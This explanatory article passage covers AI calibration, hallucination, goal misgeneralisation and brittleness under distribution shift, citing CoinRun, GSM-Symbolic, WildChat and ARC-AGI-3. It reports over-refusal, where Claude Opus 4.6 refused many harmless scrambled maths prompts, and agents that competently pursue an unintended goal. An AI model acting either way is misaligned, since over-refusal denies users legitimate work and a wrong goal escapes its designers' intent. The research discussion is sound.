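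A developer can fix the second case without changing the model's answers. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities, and the developer chooses the T that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data. With two classes, a T of about 5.4 lowers 90% confidence to 60%. This reduces the ECE to zero but doesn't correct any of the 400 wrong answers.

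A low ECE can also hide a useless model. In the clinic where 2% of people have a disease, a program that gives everyone a 2% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated and finds nobody. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a single bin with confidence c and accuracy a, it equals

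(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second is large when right and wrong answers are evenly mixed. The four cases score 0.09, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.41, where lower is better. The Brier score can also be misleading when events are rare. For example, the useless clinic program scores 0.02, which looks excellent.

### Why confidence often fails along with accuracy

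Calibration depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives 75% confidence to every photograph in a collection. Half the photographs are clear and half are blurred, and the model is right on 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the model is then deployed on blurred photographs only, its ECE rises to 0.20, although its output for any given photograph has not changed.

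If a model's confidence were exactly right for each individual input, the model would stay calibrated under covariate shift even as its accuracy fell, because covariate shift changes how often inputs occur but not their correct answers. But an ordinary calibration test checks only averages over familiar inputs, and the training data contain little information about inputs that seldom or never occur.

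In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, made in the same way as ImageNet-C. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the damage grew. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
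|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged pictures but helped less as the damage increased. The four cases suggest why. A model that is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence on familiar inputs needs no correction there, so the developer would choose T = 1, which leaves the 40-point gap on the new inputs unchanged. When the task was to predict clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse after the researchers scrambled some of the input categories, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

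Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave the best results on images. Networks trained from different starting points tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which makes their averaged prediction less confident. On the advertising task, the method was no better than an ordinary network by median expected calibration error. It also did not solve a harder problem, in which the researchers trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. None of the available answers was right for the added sequences. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

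Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explained part of this overconfidence mathematically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score for every class is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a straight line, which eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others generally grows in proportion to the distance.

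With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−gap). If the gap is 0.5 times the distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, as long as no two classes' scores have identical slopes in the region. Temperature scaling only delays this. With T = 2, the model reaches 99.3% at a distance of 20 instead of 10.

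The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also concerns inputs very far from the training data, whereas brittleness concerns small changes. Still, it shows that a network's structure can produce high confidence without any evidence for the prediction. By contrast, Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose scores depend on an input's closeness to the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from every example.

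Ovadia and colleagues saw no benefit from doubling the number of filters in their networks. But later research by Wiles and colleagues, cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), found that larger models and larger training sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

### Confidence scores from language models

A developer can get a confidence score from a language model by using its word probabilities, asking it to write down a percentage, or generating several answers and seeing how often they agree.

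These scores can be wrong without any shift. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, and less so after further training with rewards, according to OpenAI charts reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested commercially available models, following a plan registered in advance. On average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. The gap was wider on hard tasks, and on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. This pattern suggests that a shift could cause overconfidence by making the task harder, so that the model's accuracy falls by more than its confidence.

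Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in words or numbers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that answered at random with calibrated confidence.

Training can improve these scores, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a factual multiple-choice question correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. In other domains they followed consistency, which is how strongly a model's probabilities concentrate on one answer. The link to consistency appeared early in training, before the link to accuracy,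 and held across datasets. Consistency is often a useful clue, since a model with no relevant information may spread its probability over several answers. But it is misleading when a model puts 95% of its probability on the same wrong answer every time.

Studies of particular correction methods report a similar limit, though most of the methods help. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence scores on some languages and tested them on others. The average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw word probabilities. A variant of the method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the kind of mathematics changed. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence on shifted data, and that its own training method removed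 most of the rest. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give confidence scores on mathematics problems and tested them on general questions. Calibration improved there too, but the paper still calls it challenging on unfamiliar tasks.

### False statements without any shift

Hallucination is plausible generated content that is false or unsupported by its source. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would hallucinate even if users' questions came from exactly the same distribution as the training text and that text contained no errors. On their account, hallucination isn't limited to unusual questions, for which a model has few relevant examples.

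They compare generating true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. All the training text comes from V. A statement is "likely" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model can then serve as a classifier that labels likely statements valid and all others false. The test for this classifier draws half its statements from the training distribution and half at random from E.

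Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of training text that is not likely, plus the share of false statements that are likely. Each of these has a limit:

- Every likely falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements that are likely is no more than the model's probability of generating a likely falsehood.
- Let δ be the difference between the training text and the model's own output in how much of each is likely. The share of training text that is not likely is then at most δ plus the share of the model's output that is not likely. That output consists of unlikely falsehoods and unlikely valid statements, and the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|.

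Adding the two limits gives

rate of generated falsehoods ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Training with the usual loss also keeps δ small, because if the model gave likely statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. When nothing in the training text distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the classifier's error rate is close to one half, and the model's output must be mostly false.

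A related result predicts how often this will happen. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. If you remove one mention at random, the same birthday will be missing from the rest of the text 20% of the time. So about 20% of new questions drawn from the same distribution should concern birthdays missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model will hallucinate on at least about that share of birthday facts. Facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, cause few errors.

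"Calibrated" here means that δ is small, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE. But even a model with a low ECE can hallucinate. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its confidence is exactly right, yet the date it outputs is wrong 99.7% of the time.

Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers who select models by these scores will favour the ones that always answer.

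If each wrong answer loses L points, an answer that is right with probability p scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. One remedy had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so an ordinary ranking would have rated it as worse. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they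 would have done better by never answering.

The experiment changed the questions and the scoring, not how the developers trained the models. It supports the claim that current scores penalise caution, but it does not measure how much hallucination would fall if the scores changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination. One is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, responds to claims like Xu's by arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. The two claims may not conflict, since a model that answers "I don't know" also fails to match the truth.

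Distribution shift causes some hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues include it among several factors. It can be hard to tell which factor caused a particular error. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The question is unusual, so shift might explain the error. But DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before it answers, counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore think the main reason for the error was probably that V3 is poorly suited to the task.

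### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation concerns systems that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more frequent. In a new environment, an agent can fail because it no longer acts effectively. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts effectively, but towards something other than what the reward was meant to encourage.

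Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the second kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The training levels varied greatly, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

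"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the data did not determine which the agent would learn. This is another case of underspecification, and the rule the agent followed seems to have been easier to learn. Varying the levels in other ways did not help while the coin stayed at the right-hand end. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there, though this requires access to those levels.

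"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent wants. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path through a new level: that it is maximising some reward, or that it is following a procedure with no goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. The exact goal can remain uncertain. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, although further experiments favoured "go right". The coin also had some effect on its behaviour, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have.

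It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training rewards did not specify which mattered.

The CoinRun agent is brittle in terms of reward, which falls sharply when one coin is moved. The failure also has a separate label, pursuing the wrong goal, because the agent keeps its skill. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can make the failure more dangerous, since a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one causes only accidents. Their evidence comes from small games, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often they would occur in more capable systems.

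### Overlapping labels and hard cases

These labels overlap so much that they may seem too vague to be useful. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats miscalibration as part of hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* notes that "hallucination" can cover reasoning failures and departures from instructions, and uses "confabulation" only for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. Calling every false chatbot output a hallucination doesn't help identify the cause. The CoinRun agent fits the labels of both brittleness and pursuing the wrong goal. A model that loses accuracy on new inputs without losing confidence is both brittle and miscalibrated.

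This is a good reason not to sort failures into four separate categories, but a weaker reason to abandon the four questions, because their answers vary independently and lead to different repairs. Temperature scaling can correct confidence scores that are always too high, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as someone's birthday. Training the CoinRun agent on more varied levels didn't teach it to seek the coin until the coin's position varied too.

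A test can find evidence of miscalibration without establishing whether a model is brittle. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a radiology test called RadLE 2.0 in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence. Many gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, which is evidence of miscalibration. To establish that the models were also brittle, testers would need to compare their results on familiar images and slightly different ones.

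The following cases are invented, except for the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. Each remedy in the table addresses the fault in its row and may not fix the others.

| Case | Labels that apply | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a citation on a common topic | Hallucination. Nothing about the input was unusual, so this is no evidence of brittleness. One citation cannot settle calibration. | Have the system look up sources, and give credit in training and tests for declining to answer |
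| A chatbot's summary of a contract adds a clause that most such contracts contain | Hallucination, because the source does not support it | Check each statement against the contract |
| A chatbot repeats a popular myth from its training text | Hallucination if the word means false content, but not if it means content absent from the training text | Correct the training text or add reliable sources |
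| A classifier misreads images from a new scanner with 95% confidence, after doing well on the old one | Brittleness, and miscalibration if its confidence exceeds its accuracy across many such images. If it also writes a report describing a shadow that is not there, that is hallucination too. | Train and recalibrate with labelled images from the new scanner, and have doctors read them until tests show that it works |
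| The same classifier makes as many errors, but its confidence falls to match | Brittleness only | Send low-confidence images to a doctor while collecting training images from the new scanner |
| A spam filter is right 60% of the time at 90% confidence on ordinary mail | Miscalibration only | Temperature scaling, then a better model if 60% is too low |
| A CoinRun agent runs past a coin in an unfamiliar place | Goal misgeneralisation, and brittleness as measured by reward | Vary the coin's position in training |
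| A CoinRun agent falls into lava in a slightly altered level | Brittleness, if such falls become much more common after the change. Its skill failed, so there is no sign of a wrong goal. | Train on more varied obstacles |

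## Whether broader training removes brittleness

If models fail on inputs unlike their training data, one remedy is to train them on almost everything. Developers of large language models have gone a long way in that direction, and their success supports an optimistic argument:

1. Brittleness comes from inputs outside the training distribution.
2. Broader training data bring more inputs inside it.
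3. The largest models' training data now cover almost everything that users send.
4. Brittleness will therefore become negligible.

There is good evidence that broader training data help, but weaker evidence that they already cover nearly every request. An input can count as inside the training distribution because it might have appeared in training, or because training included enough similar inputs for the model to learn from. The argument that broader training removes brittleness needs the second, stricter meaning, and a model can do very well on a held-out test without meeting it.

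### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia trained a language model from scratch to solve it. The model had the same basic design as the one behind ChatGPT, but it was trained only on solutions to the puzzle.

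Bhatia chose a million starting boards at random and had a conventional program solve them. He wrote each solution as a sequence using a set of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for "solved". The first 16 symbols in the sequence gave the starting board, and each later symbol gave the next tile to move. The model learned to predict the next symbol, so when Bhatia gave it a new board, it predicted moves.

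The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It made exactly the moves the program would have made on 2,996, found another route on two, and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and it had trained on a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to output "solved". The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

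Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. A hundred million would include about 33, but would still have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a particular board, such as the solved one. Easy boards were loosely within the training distribution, because the random draw could have produced them, but the model had almost no examples of them to learn from.

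Every solution in training passed through a board one move from the end, and the model had learned to finish from there. But its input at that point was a scrambled starting board and a long list of moves. Training never included a nearly finished board written out as the starting point. A developer who checked only which positions had occurred in training would therefore have wrongly concluded that the easy boards were covered.

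Bhatia's puzzle model is an unusually clean example of distribution shift because he knew exactly how the training data had been made. It doesn't show how often large models fail this way, since it was trained on only one puzzle. Anyone who knows that the training data lacked easy boards can add them, but developers of a general chatbot must first find out which inputs are missing.

Shortcuts and underspecification also contribute to brittleness, along with missing inputs. The Waterbirds network, for example, misclassified many waterbirds on land even though its training set included some. Broader data can correct these faults only if the added examples separate the misleading cue from the right answer.

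### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, an image model that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web instead of pictures that workers had sorted into fixed categories. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt version of the ImageNet test. CLIP models lost about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP models also lost less on several other shifts, and years of work on training methods had not produced comparable gains.

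More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so researchers compare each model with what its original accuracy would predict. If β is the line that links the two accuracies for ordinary ImageNet models, then

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on original data)

The linear fit that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the original test will get about 63% on the new one. If the model gets 69% instead, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

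CLIP used more training pictures than earlier models, and different ones. It also used captions during training, text descriptions of the categories during testing, and a different loss function. To separate the effects of these changes, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures from Flickr. They then trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Learning from text did not make the model more robust.

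They also ran the reverse experiment on about 15 million captioned web pictures. They searched the captions for category names to use as labels, discarded the captions and trained an ordinary classifier on the labeled pictures. It was about as accurate as a CLIP-style model trained on the same collection. Across their experiments, large gains in effective robustness came only from changing which pictures the models trained on. Captions helped indirectly, because developers who can use them do not need workers to label pictures and can therefore collect a much more varied set.

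The number of pictures did not explain the gains. Earlier studies had found that training models on random portions of a dataset changed their accuracy but not their effective robustness. A larger sample from the same source adds more pictures of the same kinds, whereas new sources can include kinds that the old one left out.

This is strong evidence that broader data help, but it has limits. The models in the caption experiment were far weaker than CLIP, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion assumes that the same causes operate at a much larger scale. CLIP still lost 6 points on pictures that people find no harder than the originals. Models can also lose the benefit of broad training when they are trained further on a particular task. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during such training.

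### Altered mathematics problems

Researchers can test whether a language model's training covers what users send by slightly changing a familiar problem. If the model has learned the method, new names and numbers should make little difference to its accuracy.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

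Irrelevant remarks in math problems can also cause language models to make mistakes. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced one small model's accuracy by more than 65%.

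The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. The original scores came from only 100 problems, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Fifty versions of one problem also provide less evidence than fifty separate problems, because a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. A statistical analysis that allowed for this found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

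The new versions also contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. They did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant remarks, and they tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Tests of newer models find mostly small losses. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gave 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 1.3 points when it reasoned in words. Writing and running code instead did not make it more robust. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared original olympiad problems with altered versions.

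Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rearranged the text of problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, without changing the mathematics. Their 13 transformations included reversing the order of the words and writing the problem along a zigzag path in a grid. They told the model which rule they had used, so a person could have recovered the problem with pen and paper.

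| Model | Change to the problems | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | New names and numbers, school level | 1.3 points |
| Grok 4 | Altered olympiad problems | 1.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Altered olympiad problems | 3.5 points |
| o4-mini | Altered olympiad problems | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Rearranged text | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rearranged text | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B, an open model | Rearranged text | 47% |
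| Nemotron-7B, an open model | Rearranged text | 53% |

Averages can hide large losses on particular changes. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% on the first layout and about 1% on the second. These scores depend on both decoding the text and solving the problem, and answers that exceeded the length limit counted as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attacks. The refusals are still failures for the user, but they don't show that the model could not do the mathematics.

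Models can also fail when familiar content is changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. *MemoReason* (2026) asked models questions about documents, then replaced the facts with fictitious ones while keeping the structure of each task. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7%. The models rarely gave the old factual answer, so they were not simply repeating what they had memorised. The cause of the drop remains unknown.

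Some tests find no loss. In *GeoLaux* (2025), researchers changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems, and the models' performance did not change significantly.

Leading models now cope well with new names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Earlier models' trouble with such changes was the best-known evidence of brittleness in 2024. The newer models may have learned more general methods, or their training may now include many problems with varied numbers, since GSM-Symbolic and similar tests have been public for some time. Either would help a user with a school mathematics problem, but only more general methods would help with a kind of change that nobody has yet thought to test.

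### Prompts from real users

Even small changes in the phrasing of ordinary requests can affect how well language models perform. A 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues gave 20 models more than 5,000 rewordings of the instructions for 39 tasks. According to the article *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, wording made a significant difference in 21 of the 25 tasks in the main analysis. In 15 tasks, the models tended to rank in opposite orders under some pairs of wordings.

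In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied naturally occurring changes in user requests. They took the English requests from WildChat, a collection of requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided them by period, location and type of user (how early people had started and how much they used the service). They then paired these groups to create 192 cases in which a model trained on one group's requests had to answer another's.

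For each situation, the researchers further trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned from the old group's requests and the answers OpenAI's models gave. The other learned from requests that matched the new group. Both then answered 100 new requests from the new group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how the copy trained on the old group did.

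| What changed | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The last column gives MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of text overlap. Random samples of WildChat requests scored 0.96 against each other.

The paper's 73% average loss is the share of these comparisons that the copy lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A slightly worse answer and a useless one both count as a loss, so the study cannot show how bad the answers became.

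Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different periods, yet the less-matched copy lost about twice as often in the comparison across user types. This may be partly because the comparison across periods involved a smaller difference in training data, since the better-matched copy also trained on earlier requests. Heavy users also often sent the same template repeatedly, so the better-matched copy may have trained on requests nearly identical to the test requests. Differences between places may partly reflect language, because one of the paper's example requests from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

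The study partly supports the optimistic argument, because training on matching requests clearly helped. But it also suggests that developers need to keep collecting such requests, because new tools and habits keep producing ones that older data could not contain. In an early example, a user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial". In one from five periods later, a user asked the model to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Later requests also tended to be longer and to contain more detailed instructions. However, Seegmiller and Preum did not test the largest commercial models, which train on far more varied data than the copies in the study did.

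Even if training covers almost all requests, the remaining failures can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that training covers 99% of requests and that a model answers 98% of those correctly, but only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, so complete coverage would add only half a percentage point. But someone whose work falls in the uncovered 1% gets a wrong answer half the time. Long tasks are more likely to include something unfamiliar. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unfamiliar, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of including at least one unfamiliar step.

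### Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for optimism comes from tests designed so that prior training coverage doesn't help. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments, all solvable by people, in which a system must work out the rules for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model at its March launch scored about 0.5%. Its later reports, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's model in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's in September.

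The September report also gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes each situation to the model, records earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage how much of the history the model receives. Changing the harness reduced the share of the test left unsolved from 37.3% to 0.1% with the same model.

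The system around a model can therefore matter as much as its training. A model that seems unable to handle a new situation may instead be failing to use information from twenty steps earlier, and engineers can sometimes fix that without changing the model's parameters.

Neither comparison isolates distribution shift, though. The models released between March and September differed in their training data, size and training methods, so the rise between those months has many possible causes. The two September scores come from the same model on the same environments and differ in how the system handles its memory. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester would need scores on familiar environments of the same difficulty, and ARC-AGI-3 has no such set. Outsiders also do not know how many similar games the developers used in training.

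The gains are still evidence against the most pessimistic view, that these systems can only repeat solutions from their training data. Such a system would be unlikely to solve most of a collection of unpublished environments. The main disagreement is over whether the system solved them by adapting to new rules or by recombining skills from thousands of similar games.

### Why researchers disagree

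François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, and Matthew Watson hold that a deep learning model works like a database that can also fill in answers between the patterns it has stored. In passages from the Japanese edition of their textbook, quoted by Mynavi News, they argue that whether a language model can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, not how complex. For months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilograms of steel and 1 kilogram of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilogram. On their account, more data and larger models make the stored patterns more detailed but leave them fixed, so the model can't adapt as the world changes. They want to combine deep learning with methods that build and run explicit programs.

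Their account fits the altered puzzles and the sliding tiles well. Their claim that language models fail on new problems, however simple, now looks too strong given the scores on ARC-AGI-3. They could answer that a model that reasons at length inside a well-designed harness is already partly the combination they recommend.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" describes the pattern without implying a cause. Bhatia, who links the phrase to an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, explains it as an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. His puzzle model shows why this boundary can surprise people, who expect anyone who solves hard boards to solve easy ones. The model instead did better on the kinds of board that were more common in its training.

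The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that how well training transfers depends on how accurately a task can be simulated. Robotics engineers call the difference between a training simulation and the real world the sim-to-real gap. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred without adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to transfer than walking because the floor stays still, whereas the simulation must get every force between hand and hammer right. Lee argues that Go, programming and formal mathematics resemble walking, because a computer can reproduce their rules exactly and check the results. He expects slower progress in most office work because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

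This helps explain which skills have improved fastest, but an exact simulation does not guarantee that training will cover the situations a model later faces. KataGo trained under the real rules of Go and still lost to opponents that built rings of stones its practice games seldom produced. Bhatia's training data also followed the real rules of the sliding puzzle, but it rarely included the situations in which the model failed.

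In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the optimistic argument but denies that models have become better learners. He attributes most of the recent progress to wider and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a source of such data, because it uses computing power to find successful attempts at a task and then trains the model to produce more like them. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

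One reply is that larger models need less data. Patel answers with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. When a developer divides computing power optimally between N and D, the term for model size equals β/α times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss, and the data needed would fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). This factor is roughly 8.5 with the study's values of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Patel gives the figure as about ten, which is tiny compared with the gap between people and models. But the formula describes average loss on text like the training text,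 so it does not directly predict how a larger model will handle an unfamiliar kind of input.

Patel thinks this inefficiency may not matter for many purposes. A company can add common office tasks to the training data and spread the cost over billions of uses. He doubts that this covers all work, and names software engineering as a job that regularly presents problems far from the training data.

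Other researchers expect larger models and more training to produce general ability, so that each kind of task need not be covered separately. Boris Kriuk's self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which disputes this view, describes it as an extrapolation: scale has already produced abilities nobody designed, so more scale will produce the rest. Supporters of the view can point to the fall in errors on altered mathematics problems and to gains on ARC-AGI-3. Kriuk accepts those gains but argues that scale makes narrow systems broader without making them general. This claim is hard to test until someone specifies what a broader system that isn't general would fail to do.

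### A result that would separate these views

Developers could test the disagreement by withholding one kind of task from training. They would train a series of models, each on more kinds of task than the last. They would remove every example of one kind, such as sliding puzzles, from all the training data, but include another kind that people find equally hard. All the models would use the same harness, and none could receive further training before the test. Developers would then measure the difference between each model's accuracy on the included kind and its accuracy on the withheld kind.

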